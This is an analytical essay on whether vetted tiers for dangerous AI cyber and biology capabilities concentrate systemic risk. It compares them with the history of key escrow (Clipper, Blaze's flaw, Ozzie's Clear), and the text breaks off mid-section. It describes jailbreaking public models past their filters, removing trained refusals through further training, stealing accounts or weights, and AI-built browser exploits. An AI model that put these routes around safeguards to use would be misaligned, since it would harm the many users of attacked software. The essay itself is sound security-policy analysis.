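# Does restricting dangerous AI capability to a few trusted accounts concentrate systemic risk?

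## How restricted access to dangerous AI abilities works

During 2026 the leading AI companies began to restrict some abilities of their strongest models to users they had vetted. Most of these abilities are in cybersecurity, where a model can find a flaw in widely used software and write the code to exploit it. Others are in biology. Whether these restrictions lower the total danger is open to dispute. Cryptographers have argued against key escrow, in which a third party stores copies of decryption keys so that authorised others can read the data, because keeping many keys in one place makes that place a more valuable target. If a few trusted accounts hold the most dangerous AI abilities, one theft might likewise harm a great many people who had no part in the arrangement, which is roughly what "systemic risk" means.

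The question became pressing because AI models became good at finding security flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had kept from the public. Outsiders used the model without authorisation in April, and in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to the model's successors.

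### Dual use and the filters

Cybersecurity is dual use, meaning that the same ability serves attack and defence. A hospital's security team will often check whether a software flaw matters by writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and running it against a test copy of the software. A criminal would write much the same program. Anthropic gives this overlap as the reason its public models have safeguards that "block most cyber work" (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

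The blocking happens in two layers. The outer layer consists of classifiers, programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and flag text in a forbidden category. The inner layer is the model's training, which leads it to decline some requests even when no classifier flags them. Some flagged requests go to a weaker model instead of being refused. Claude Fable 5.1, a public Anthropic model, will look for vulnerabilities in software, but Anthropic explains in *Made with Fable 5.1* that its safeguards redirect requests for exploits and penetration testing to the company's less capable Opus models. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find the weak points.

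A privileged access tier gives vetted users AI abilities that the provider blocks for the public. The provider loosens one or both of these layers for them but keeps some uses blocked for everyone. Cycode, a security company that joined Anthropic's programme, says Anthropic unlocks high-risk dual-use work for verified customers but doesn't unlock prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, for anyone.

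*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how OpenAI's access levels differ. OpenAI asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, a common piece of web software. The default GPT-5.5 refused and offered harmless substitutes, such as a scanner that checks which version a server runs. The same model with trusted access wrote the exploit but refused to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had opened to a smaller group, carried out the attack and took control of the test machine.

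By August the differences between access levels had grown. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model complied with a set of advanced requests, including ones to bypass a login or chain several exploits. The public GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them, the same model at the lower trusted level with 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber at the upper trusted level with 95.0%. OpenAI chose the requests itself, and these rates measure willingness, not skill. The two models were closer in skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better at turning known flaws into working exploits, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a harder exploit test in its standard setting and on a test of finding and reporting flaws.

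Anthropic says that Fable 5.1, its public model, and Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users, are the same model with different safeguards. So the capability gap, the difference between what a privileged account can get from AI and what anyone can get without one, is largely a difference in what users are permitted to do. A person who finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the public model past its filters, gets much of what the account holder has without stealing anything. Anthropic commissioned two outside organisations to attack Fable 5.1's cyber filters, along with automated attacks by the testing firm Gray Swan, and reported no jailbreak of critical severity.

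Trusted accounts are needed alongside filters because filters also catch legitimate work. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, researchers objected that it rerouted their questions on biology, chemistry and security to an older model (pharmaphorum, *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*). Anthropic later cut interruptions from its cyber filters by around 60% per coding session, but it kept blocking penetration testing and exploit writing, which many security professionals do daily.

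### How the programmes grew

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among the first members (Nolan, 2026). In June it added about 150 organisations from over 15 countries to the original 50 or so, bringing in more power and water suppliers, healthcare providers and hardware makers. Anthropic looked for members whose code many others depend on, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That makes sense as a way to choose whom to protect first, but it also gave accounts to organisations that attackers already had the strongest reasons to break into.

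Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program alongside Glasswing. At first, the programme offered one level of looser filters on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and did not include Mythos. In October, Anthropic merged it with Glasswing into one programme with three tiers, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Glasswing members move to the highest tier and do not need new approval for current models, according to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

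OpenAI started its counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026, according to The Machine Herald (2026), an automated news site. It too had three levels from the start: ordinary users, users who had passed an identity check, and security researchers invited by OpenAI. In August, OpenAI named the two trusted levels Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

Both companies describe these programmes as a head start for defenders. In June Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as strong as Mythos within six to twelve months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. It has also tried sharing the benefit without giving out accounts. Since August its product Claude Security has used Mythos to scan customers' code and return findings with suggested fixes, without letting customers prompt Mythos directly. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities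 of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can steer it, and that a tool which returns only patches or alerts carries much less risk. The reasoning is sound, though some risk remains. A stolen list of unpatched flaws would still help an attacker, but it covers only one customer's code and doesn't give the thief access to the model to scan anyone else's.

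### Anthropic's three tiers

The table follows Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of the start of December 2026. Several of the rules mention API keys, which are secret strings that a program sends with each request in place of a person logging in.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it opens | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
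| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of offensive security work, such as testers' certificates, an accreditation or a redacted test report | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow; the US government takes part in the review |
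| User limit | None by default; an individual's access covers one person | 75 | 25 |
| Login | Multi-factor; phishing-resistant from December 15, 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
| API keys | Seven-day life; none from December 15, 2026 | Replaced every seven days, or turned off (see below) | Replaced every seven days, or turned off (see below) |
| Background checks | Not required | Required | Required |
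| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions |
| Banned in every tier | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | Same | Same |

Anthropic's instructions on API keys conflict for the upper two tiers. Applicants must attest that they replace keys at least every seven days, but the set-up steps for Claude Console, the company's developer platform, require them to turn keys off. The stricter rule probably applies in Console, since a workspace there stays inactive until it meets the requirements.

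The phrase "a few trusted accounts" fits the right-hand columns much better than the left. An independent researcher with a paid subscription and a passport can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. All three tiers include the Mythos models but differ in how much the safeguards allow. Anthropic doesn't intend to keep the group small. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber abilities.

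Much of the security in the upper tiers relies on customers attesting that they run background checks, control their staff's devices and limit outbound network traffic. Software enforces other rules. Every administrator counts towards an organisation's limit of 75 or 25 users, and an organisation in Console that exceeds its limit loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back under. Within the limit, the customer's own administrator chooses the users, but only from the team named in the application.

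Anthropic requires data retention so that it can monitor for misuse, but customers who already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models may use the programme internally with no data retained. For now, some privileged accounts therefore leave fewer records than others. Anthropic is building a replacement that would keep the records in cloud storage controlled by the customer, who would do any human review by default.

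### OpenAI's levels and the passkey rule

OpenAI's terms of late November 2026 are broadly similar. Standard users get the ordinary models with standard safeguards. Daybreak Blue, open to individuals and organisations, reduces refusals on several of those models for defensive work. Daybreak Red, open to approved organisations and a few individuals by exception, adds the specialised cyber models, though the strongest of them, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. OpenAI loosens the safeguards on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only under Red; Blue users get them with standard safeguards. Anthropic, by contrast, includes its newest Mythos model in every tier.

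The companies differ more on how a user logs in. An ordinary second factor, such as a code sent by text message, does little against phishing because the victim types both password and code into a fake page, and the attacker passes them to the real site within seconds. Phishing-resistant authentication means logging in with a hardware key or passkey that a fake website cannot capture and reuse. The device signs a fresh challenge from the website with a private cryptographic key that it stores. The browser ties that signature to the address of the site it is visiting, so a signature obtained by a fake site does not work on the real one. Google, Microsoft and GitHub already use the underlying standards, FIDO2 and WebAuthn (Help Net Security, *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys*).

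OpenAI tightened its login rule for individuals in stages. From June 1, individuals with access to its most permissive models had to turn on a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys, which could be stored in software. In August, OpenAI announced that they would need physical keys from September 1. Its current terms gave existing users until October 1 and state that software and synced passkeys do not count. Organisations follow separate onboarding rules. Under the May terms, they could attest that their own single sign-on system resists phishing instead of using the passkey setting.

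An individual with Daybreak Blue already needs a hardware key to log in, while an individual with Anthropic's Defense Access can use any kind of multi-factor authentication until December 15. The gap is short, but it falls in the tier with the loosest entry requirements.

Providers have good reason to concentrate on the login. The US cybersecurity agency CISA writes in its *Hybrid Identity Solutions Guidance* that weaknesses in identity management played a key role in several recent high-profile incidents. Still, a passkey protects only the moment of signing in. It doesn't stop malicious software on a laptop where the user has already logged in, or an employee who misuses legitimate access. Nor does it protect an API key, which a thief can copy and use from anywhere unless something else prevents it. This explains the seven-day limits in the table, and also why Anthropic is steering customers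 towards Workload Identity Federation, which *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes as a system that replaces fixed keys with short-lived credentials, each valid for a limited set of actions. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI requires customers to register the internet addresses from which they will send requests, so that a stolen key should fail from any other address.

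### Access for biology

Anthropic controls access to biology and cyber capabilities separately, so approval in one field does not carry over to the other, and the cyber tiers leave the biology filters unchanged. The public Fable models pass life sciences research questions to Opus models. Professionals who need more access must go through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic set up with the US government. The programme had only its first participants when Mythos 5.1 came out.

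OpenAI offers vetted organisations two routes. One loosens restrictions on its mainline models, and the other gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Rosalind*, programmatic access to that model requires an eligibility review and approval of the organisation. The terms for the mainline route, in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, address insider risk more than the cyber terms do. They cover channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews, and separation of duties for privileged roles, so that no one person controls an entire sensitive process. The customer names someone to oversee use of the programme and must tell OpenAI about any suspected unauthorised access within 24 hours.

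### What an attacker might take

Nearly all of these rules control access through the user's account, so a thief who gets into a privileged account, or copies its API key, can do whatever the victim's tier allows. The requests still run on the provider's machines, under whatever monitoring applies to that customer, and the provider can close the account once someone notices the theft. The universal bans also still apply, although a thief can avoid a ban on "stated malicious intent" by not stating any.

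A more ambitious attacker could target the provider's staff and systems that approve users, set what each may do and withdraw access. With control of these, the attacker could approve invented companies, raise an ordinary account to the top tier, or keep a stolen account active after the victim had reported it. They could also lock out every legitimate defender at once. The published terms offer little protection against this because they bind customers, not the provider's employees. Customers' administrators manage access for their own organisations, so an attacker who took over one of their accounts could give away that organisation's unused places.

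The last target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the provider, given enough computing power, and then no classifier, login rule or account closure has any effect. The model's trained refusals would remain at first, but further training can remove them, as OpenAI showed when it built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol. The weights would exist with or without a privileged tier, which matters for the escrow comparison. Fable and Mythos are one model, so if Anthropic closed its trusted programmes and served only the public version, the same file could still be stolen. OpenAI's cyber models are a partial exception because they were trained specifically for its trusted users.

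Security engineers use the term "single point of failure" for one component whose failure or theft defeats the whole system. Which of the three targets qualifies depends on the system's aim. If the aim is to keep these abilities from every attacker, every privileged account is a single point of failure, because compromising any one of them is enough. If the aim is only to stop attackers from getting the abilities on a large scale or permanently, compromising one account is normally not enough, but a single break-in that reaches the administration or the weights could be.

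## Key escrow and the case against it

Without the key, nobody can realistically read a message encrypted with a strong modern cipher. To get around this for phone calls, the US government proposed an encryption microchip called Clipper in April 1993. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key from the moment of manufacture and release it only for lawful wiretaps. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), people rarely used the word "escrow" in cryptography before Clipper, though the underlying ideas were older.

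A telephone accessory that AT&T announced in 1992 prompted the plan. The box sat between a phone's base and its handset and encrypted calls. Matt Blaze recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials worried about criminals using it to defeat wiretaps. They persuaded AT&T to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a significant quantity of the new boxes, at over $1,000 each. The Federal Register (1994) notice announcing the standard called its use "totally voluntary", but the government could also press companies to adopt it through export controls. US law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed an arms licence to export a product with strong encryption, and officials offered much easier terms for Clipper.

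### How Clipper worked

The *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), issued by NIST, the US government's standards agency, described Clipper's functions but not its cipher, which was classified. Denning and Smid's article *Key Escrowing Today* (September 1994) gives a much fuller account. Neither was a neutral observer, since Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST and Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the system at the government's invitation.

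Each phone call had its own session key, which both phones used to encrypt and decrypt the conversation. Each chip also had a permanent unit key, which never encrypted speech and existed only to give the government access to calls. All the chips shared a third key, called the family key.

Technicians programmed the chips in a secure room with officers from NIST and a division of the Treasury present. A workstation generated a random unit key for each chip and split it into two parts, neither of which revealed anything about the key on its own. It encrypted both parts with another key that nobody could rebuild without numbers from both agencies, then copied them to floppy disks. NIST's officers took one set of parts and the Treasury's officers took the other. Each agency stored its disks in safes that needed two people to open.

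When a call began, the phones agreed on a session key, and each chip sent a 128-bit block called the law enforcement access field. The field contained the 80-bit session key encrypted with the sending chip's unit key, the chip's 32-bit serial number, and a 16-bit checksum. A checksum is a short number, computed from other data, that lets a receiver detect tampering. The sending chip encrypted the whole field with the family key. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had received a field with a valid checksum, so a user could not leave the field out.

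To listen to an encrypted call, an agency went through these steps:

1. It obtained a court order, had the phone company pass it the target's line, and ran the call through a special computer called a decrypt processor.
2. The processor used the family key to open the access field and read the chip's serial number.
3. The agency sent the serial number to NIST and the Treasury and certified that it had lawful authority for the wiretap. A government lawyer had to confirm this.
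4. Two officers from each agency took the right part of the unit key from their safe and carried it by hand to the place where the investigators were listening.
5. The processor combined the two parts into the unit key, used the unit key to decrypt the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the call.

One chip's unit key was enough to hear both sides of a conversation, because both phones used the same session key. The investigators had to erase the unit key when their legal authority ran out and confirm the erasure to both agencies.

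Clipper used a two-of-two threshold scheme, so NIST and the Treasury had to act together to recover a key. Neither a thief who emptied NIST's safes nor a corrupt Treasury official acting alone would have had anything usable. Critics called Clipper a master key for the government, but the cryptographers who opposed escrow were objecting to a system that had already taken the obvious precaution of splitting trust.

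The split had gaps. The whole unit key existed for a time on the workstation that generated it, and again in the decrypt processor. Both agencies also belonged to the executive branch and followed the same rules for releasing keys, which the Attorney General had written. A convincing false certification might have fooled both, which would have been a common-cause failure, where one event defeats several supposedly independent safeguards. When Denning and Smid wrote, the agencies had not yet released any working keys, so nobody had tried the procedure on a real case.

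### Blaze's discovery

Blaze was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs. The National Security Agency, which had designed Clipper, gave him a card containing a more advanced version of the chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. He wanted to know what stopped a user from sending a fake access field, and he found little besides a 16-bit checksum. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one in 65,536 made-up fields would pass by chance. A user could keep testing fakes on a chip until it accepted one. The message would still have the full strength of the cipher and the recipient would notice nothing, but a government wiretapper would find nothing useful in the field.

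The government played this down. In a June statement, *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994), the agency wrote that its researchers had known users could defeat the access field and had accepted this because doing so took a lot of time and trouble. Denning and Smid put the search at about 42 minutes, which they pointed out was far too slow for a phone call. They added that AT&T's box gave users no way to test fakes and that later cards could lock up after too many bad attempts. These points are fair for phones but less reassuring for email, where a 42-minute wait matters little to the sender, and the card Blaze tested was intended for email.

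The flaw let users hide their messages from the government but didn't let strangers read them, so it isn't evidence about whether stored keys attract thieves. It does show that even the NSA found designing a sound escrow system hard.

In a 2018 Wired article reprinted by Columbia Engineering, Steven Levy credits Blaze's discovery with killing Clipper. Blaze himself thinks escrow would have failed anyway, partly because a growing database of keys was such an attractive target and partly because of cost. Software could already encrypt messages for almost nothing, while Clipper required people to buy a special chip. By the end of the 1990s the government had relaxed the export rules and given up on escrow.

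### Who holds the keys

Before it gave up, the government tried several successors to Clipper, mostly under the name "key recovery". As late as November 1998, NIST had a draft federal standard for such products, *Requirements for Key Recovery Products* (1998). The proposals differed mainly in who would hold the keys.

| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | How someone recovers data | What a thief of the keys could read |
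|---|---|---|---|
| Government agents, as in Clipper | Two agencies, each with one part of every key | An investigating agency certifies a lawful wiretap, without the user's knowledge | Any Clipper call the thief can intercept, but only with both parts |
| Commercial third party | One or more escrow companies | The customer asks for its own keys; under government rules, police could ask too | Data belonging to all of that escrow company's customers |
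| A company's own recovery | The company's own staff | A manager or administrator retrieves the key, usually with the user's knowledge | That company's data |
| Device maker | The manufacturer of the phone or computer | Police send the maker an encrypted passcode from a device they have seized | Any of that maker's devices that the thief has in hand |

SecureKEES was a commercial key escrow system. According to *Descriptions of Key Escrow Systems*, employees registered their private encryption keys with one or more escrow agents their corporation chose, and either the sender's or the receiver's key was enough to recover a message.

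A company that keeps its own spare keys has a much easier job than an escrow agent who serves the police. It rarely needs the keys in a hurry, so it can put them in a bank's safe deposit box, and the people who ask for one are usually colleagues whom the administrator knows by sight. Many corporations keep spare keys for the encrypted disks on staff laptops. This also helps the police, because an investigator who wants a rogue trader's files can serve a legal notice on the chief executive of the trader's bank.

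US officials were reluctant to let an organisation be the only holder of its own keys. The government's *Key Escrow Agent Criteria [Draft]* (1995) left open whether this could ever be allowed, because investigators needed to get keys from someone independent of the person under surveillance. That worry is reasonable if the suspect runs the company. But it meant the safest arrangement was the least useful for secret surveillance, so the government kept asking for riskier ones.

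In 2014, Apple began encrypting iPhones by default, using encryption that it could not unlock itself. US officials then pressed for a law requiring vendors to keep the ability to decrypt. Pfefferkorn's *The Risks of "Responsible Encryption"* describes this demand as presenting "intractable problems".

### The danger of gathering keys together

Eleven cryptographers and security researchers published the standard case against escrow in 1997 and updated it a year later as *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998). They included Blaze; Whitfield Diffie, who co-created public-key cryptography; and Ronald Rivest, who co-invented the RSA cipher. When the FBI and the British prime minister revived the idea, all eleven wrote *Keys Under Doormats* with four new colleagues (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). Both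 groups argued from their experience of building and breaking such systems. They ran no experiments and did not try to measure how much escrow would help the police.

Of the authors' six main arguments, only the argument that a store of keys invites attack depends entirely on concentration. People often remember it as the whole case. Some critics complained that the 1997 report assumed one huge central database. The authors replied that most of the risks came from what governments wanted the system to do, whether it had one key holder or thousands.

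Someone who steals an escrow agent's keys can read every customer's messages, not just one person's. In the worst design, every device encrypts its session keys with the agent's single public key, so the matching private key becomes a single point of failure. The 1998 paper noted that several commercial products worked in almost exactly this way. It added that every encrypted message would have to indicate where police could recover its key, which would also tell attackers where to go.

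Suppose an attacker has the same chance, *p*, of breaking into any escrow agent. If one agent holds all *N* keys, the expected loss is *pN*. If 1,000 agents hold *N*/1,000 keys each, the expected loss is still *pN*. But the chance of losing every key is *p* with one agent and *p*¹⁰⁰⁰ with 1,000 agents, which is effectively zero as long as the break-ins are independent. Concentration therefore makes a total loss much more likely, even if the expected loss stays the same. It probably raises *p* too, because getting more keys justifies a more expensive attack, although a large agent can also afford better security than a small one. The 1998 paper expected the attacker's greater incentive to matter more, which is probably right for attackers with the resources of a government.

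Their argument about insiders depends only partly on concentration. A key holder's employee may abuse the job because of greed, ideology or blackmail, and doesn't need to break in. Insiders at Telecom Italia apparently did this with the company's wiretapping equipment. Any system with human staff has this problem, but the damage one person can do depends on how many keys that person can reach. Splitting each key between two holders helps a good deal, as Clipper's paired officers and double-locked safes illustrate. It doesn't help against a dishonest investigator whose paperwork looks valid, because both holders will hand over their parts.

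### Problems that more key holders would not solve

#### Complexity

Secure systems are hard to build, and each new function gives designers another chance to make a mistake. To answer one request, a key recovery centre would have to check the identities of the officer and the target, the court order and the dates it covers, then recover the right key, send it securely to the right person and log everything. "The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption" (1998) counted more than 800 encryption products worldwide and expected thousands of recovery agents. By then, people had found weaknesses in most escrow designs, including the NSA's, after they were first implemented.

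Such mistakes can last for years. In 1978, researchers published the Needham–Schroeder protocol, a method for two computers to prove their identities to each other, and nobody reported its flaw until 1995. US export rules of the 1990s forced companies to include weak encryption options in web software, and attackers could still exploit those options two decades later.

Splitting keys among more holders makes this problem worse. Abelson and colleagues estimated in 1998 that cutting each key in half would at least double the cost of running the recovery agents. It would also require new machinery to reassemble the halves quickly, and that machinery could have its own flaws.

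#### Loss of forward secrecy

A system has forward secrecy if stealing the key to one conversation does not help the thief read any other. Systems usually achieve this by creating a fresh key for each conversation and deleting it at the end. Long-term keys serve only to prove who is speaking. An intruder who breaks into the network can therefore read only what passes between the break-in and its discovery.

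Escrow has to undo this, because investigators can't decrypt last month's call unless someone has kept the means of doing so. Abelson and colleagues argued in 2015 that if the police want to be able to look back over a year of messages, that whole year of messages is at risk. A Clipper chip's unit key would have decrypted every recorded call ever made with that chip.

Many modern systems also use the same temporary key to prove that nobody has altered or forged a message. Anyone who gets that key from an escrow agent can forge messages as well as read them.

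This loss doesn't depend on gathering many people's keys in one place. Someone who kept a private archive of their own old session keys would also lose forward secrecy. An escrow store becomes more valuable to an attacker as old keys accumulate, even if it holds only one user's keys. The argument doesn't apply to stored files, because the owner of an encrypted disk has to keep the key to use the disk at all.

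#### Fast access for many agencies

US rules in the late 1990s required recovery agents to answer a government request within two hours, day or night. More than 17,000 US law enforcement agencies might have made such requests. An agent would have to decide quickly whether an unfamiliar officer was genuine, and anyone who stole one officer's digital signature could forge requests for many more keys.

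Clipper's designers faced the same pressure for speed. Their first system relied on locked safes and on officers carrying disks by hand. They planned to replace it with one that sent the key parts electronically, so that investigators could start listening within two hours of certifying their request. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues argued that rapid access makes it impractical to split keys or keep them offline, which are normal precautions for anything so valuable. They may have overstated the problem with splitting, since Clipper's planned system would still have divided each key between two holders. But both holders' computers would have been online and running similar software, so one flaw might have exposed both.

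The number of requesters causes this problem, along with the hurry, and it would remain with one key holder or a hundred.

#### Conflicting jurisdictions

Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2015 that jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle. If a British company makes a messaging app and Chinese citizens use it, must the company give access to the Chinese police? Would French and German firms buy a system that the US government could read? A law requiring every phone sold in the United States to contain an FBI key would not cover phones that travellers bring in, and those might matter most in a terrorism case.

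This conflict would exist whether the keys were concentrated or dispersed. A single worldwide key holder would have to choose which governments to obey. If each country had its own holder, there would be many more places to attack, some of them under governments that abuse the power.

### Ray Ozzie's proposal

The best-known attempt to answer these arguments came from Ray Ozzie, the creator of Lotus Notes and a former chief software architect at Microsoft. He believed experts had exaggerated when they said nobody could build safe access for the police. His scheme, Clear, covered only locked phones.

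The phone's maker would create a pair of matching keys, putting the public key in every phone and keeping the private key in a tamper-resistant machine inside a vault. Each phone would generate a secret PIN and store a copy encrypted with the public key, so that only the maker could read it. Police with a court order and the phone in their possession would bring up the encrypted PIN and send it to the maker. The maker's staff would go into the vault, decrypt the PIN and send it back. When the police used the PIN, a chip inside the phone would destroy itself, freezing the phone's contents and making the phone permanently unusable.

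Clear avoids much of what was wrong with Clipper. Nobody could use it to listen to calls, so forward secrecy in communications would survive. Each encrypted PIN stays on its own phone, so there would be no central database. A thief who copied the maker's private key would still need to get hold of each phone. An owner who got a phone back would know at once that someone had opened it.

The private key itself remains a concentrated target. Ozzie's strongest argument was that companies such as Apple already protect keys of similar importance and could protect one more in the same way. These companies use a signing key to mark each software update as genuine, and phones install an update only if its signature is valid. A thief with that key could put billions of users at risk, but people accept the danger because phones need updates. Levy quotes Butler Lampson, a Turing Award winner, calling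 Ozzie's approach "completely reasonable", and reports that the security researcher Stefan Savage was working on something similar.

Critics replied that the two kinds of key differ in how often companies use them. A company signs new software perhaps once a month, on a schedule it chooses, so it can take elaborate precautions each time. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2018), in *Ray Ozzie's crypto proposal*, expected a company to need its unlocking key several times a day and thousands of times a year. If each use carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing the key, a figure chosen purely for illustration, twelve uses a year would give about a 0.01% chance of exposure, and 5,000 uses would give about 5%. The real figures are unknown, and the risk per use would probably also grow, since people get careless with daily tasks. Ozzie answered that large companies already run secure key systems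 at scale, such as the one Apple uses to verify thousands of app developers.

Misuse of a signing key is also easier to notice than misuse of a decryption key. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that a stolen signing key is useful only for putting false software on somebody's device. Investigators may find that software, and the company can then cancel the key. Thieves have stolen signing keys before, and the makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, used keys issued to legitimate companies. Decrypting stolen data leaves no such trace. Security is adequate when an attack costs more than the attacker can expect to gain, and a key that someone can use secretly for years is worth far more than one that stops working soon after its first use. Precautions that are adequate for a signing key may therefore be too weak for a decryption key.

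The point about frequency is hard to answer, because companies would have to use the system often if police want thousands of phones opened. Clear is harder to use secretly, because a thief needs the phone itself and destroys it in the process. That makes it a poor tool for a spy who wants to search a laptop bag and put everything back, but it wouldn't matter to a thief who never meant to return the phone.

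Clear could also be attacked without stealing the key. When Ozzie presented it at Columbia University in January 2018, the cryptographer Eran Tromer described a way to trick the police into unlocking the wrong phone. A criminal sets up a phone to display the encrypted PIN of someone else's phone, such as a company executive's, and lets the police seize it. The police get a valid court order, the manufacturer decrypts the PIN, and when the police type it into the seized phone, that phone sends it to the criminal. Ozzie said he could fix this. The example supports the argument about complexity more than the one about concentration, because the vault and its staff would have worked as intended.

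In *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2018), the same five critics assessed the scheme again, using a list of questions that a National Academies committee had drawn up for such proposals. They could not answer most of the questions because Ozzie had not said how a maker would check requests or deal with foreign governments. They warned that anyone who obtained a maker's private key would put all of that maker's phones at risk. They allowed that a safe system based on Clear was possible but did not find it plausible. This position is more careful than claiming that nobody can ever build one, and it leaves the burden of proof with whoever proposes the system.

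### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

NIST withdrew the Clipper standard as obsolete in October 2015, but governments still ask for access. The main dispute of 2025 was over cloud backups. Early that year, newspapers reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which Apple holds no key. In February Apple stopped offering the setting in the United Kingdom. British users who back up their phones to Apple's cloud now rely on its standard protection, under which Apple keeps the keys and can hand over data in response to a legal order. Britain thus ended up with something close to the device-maker arrangement, though no one had designed a new escrow system.

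The order also led to the kind of dispute between jurisdictions that Abelson and colleagues had predicted. It reportedly covered users outside Britain, and American officials objected. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. By October, newspapers were reporting a new order limited to British users.

After Chinese hackers broke into US phone networks in 2024, FBI officials recommended that people use encrypted messaging, though the bureau had campaigned for decades for access to encrypted communications. In June 2025 the European Commission published a plan for giving police lawful access to data. It also scheduled a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, to look for ways to let investigators in without weakening security for everyone else.

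## The escrow argument restated for AI access

For the case against key escrow to work against privileged AI accounts as well, several claims about AI have to be true:

1. Restricting a model's dangerous abilities creates a capability gap between privileged accounts and everyone else.
2. The gap gives stolen access a price.
3. Attackers respond to the price, and some of them succeed.
4. A successful theft harms many third parties and is hard to stop.
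5. No feasible alternative carries less total risk.

If the first four claims are true, restricted access creates systemic risk. Defenders of restriction rely on the fifth, which would justify keeping the privileged tiers despite that risk, so critics have to show that it is false. Critics of escrow did this easily, because people could keep using ordinary encryption. It is harder for a dangerous AI ability, because the obvious alternatives to restricting it are giving it to everyone and giving it to nobody, and either could be worse.

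Premise 1 is true only if the public model's filters hold and other developers lag behind, since a thief has little use for a restricted account if an equally capable model with weaker filters is free to download. Premise 2 is true only if someone values the extra work at more than the theft costs and can't get it done for less some other way, such as by hiring a human hacker.

Premise 3 is the easiest to satisfy because a handful of successes is enough. Premise 4 holds only if the thief attacks something that many people use and the damage continues after the provider closes the account. The damage could easily continue, because an exploit, once written, is a file on the thief's own computer. Premise 5 is a comparison whose result may change with the number of accounts.

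### Which thefts are systemic

Systemic risk is the risk that a single failure by one person or organisation harms many others who had no part in it, through something they all depend on. A thousand unrelated burglaries do a lot of harm, but no single failure causes them, so they aren't systemic.

Suppose a thief steals a payroll clerk's password at a firm with 400 employees and diverts a month's wages. This one failure hurts 400 people, but the harm stays within the firm, so the theft isn't systemic. It would be systemic if the clerk worked for a payroll company that pays the staff of 20,000 other firms.

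A certificate authority is a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Browsers accept a certificate from any authority on a built-in list. A thief who takes over one authority can therefore make a valid-looking certificate for a bank that has never dealt with it, and use the certificate to impersonate the bank to customers whose traffic the thief can intercept. The risk is clearly systemic, because the customers depend on the authority through their browsers even though they have probably never heard of it. Browser makers can end the attack by removing the authority from the list, but that also breaks every honest website that bought its certificates there.

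The third case is a thief using a privileged AI account to find flaws in widely used software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) gives an idea of the scale. The experiment used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that its Chinese developer, Z.ai, lets anyone download. The model studied security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users, worked out which flaws they repaired, and wrote attacks on those flaws. With about $1,000 of computing, it could build a web page that read the files and stole the saved passwords of anyone who opened it. The model compromised six recent releases of Firefox, which has about 200 million users.

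An attack like that meets the definition if the thief targets something like Firefox. If the thief uses the same account to break into one company's server, the case is closer to the stolen payroll password. It also differs from the certificate authority case because Firefox users don't depend on anybody's AI account. The account is only a tool for breaking the browser they share, and another tool might do just as well. Ament and colleagues did it with a free model. The harm therefore counts against restricted access only when the stolen account let the thief do something that free models could not.

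### What a stolen account is worth

A simple formula captures how the price depends on the gap:

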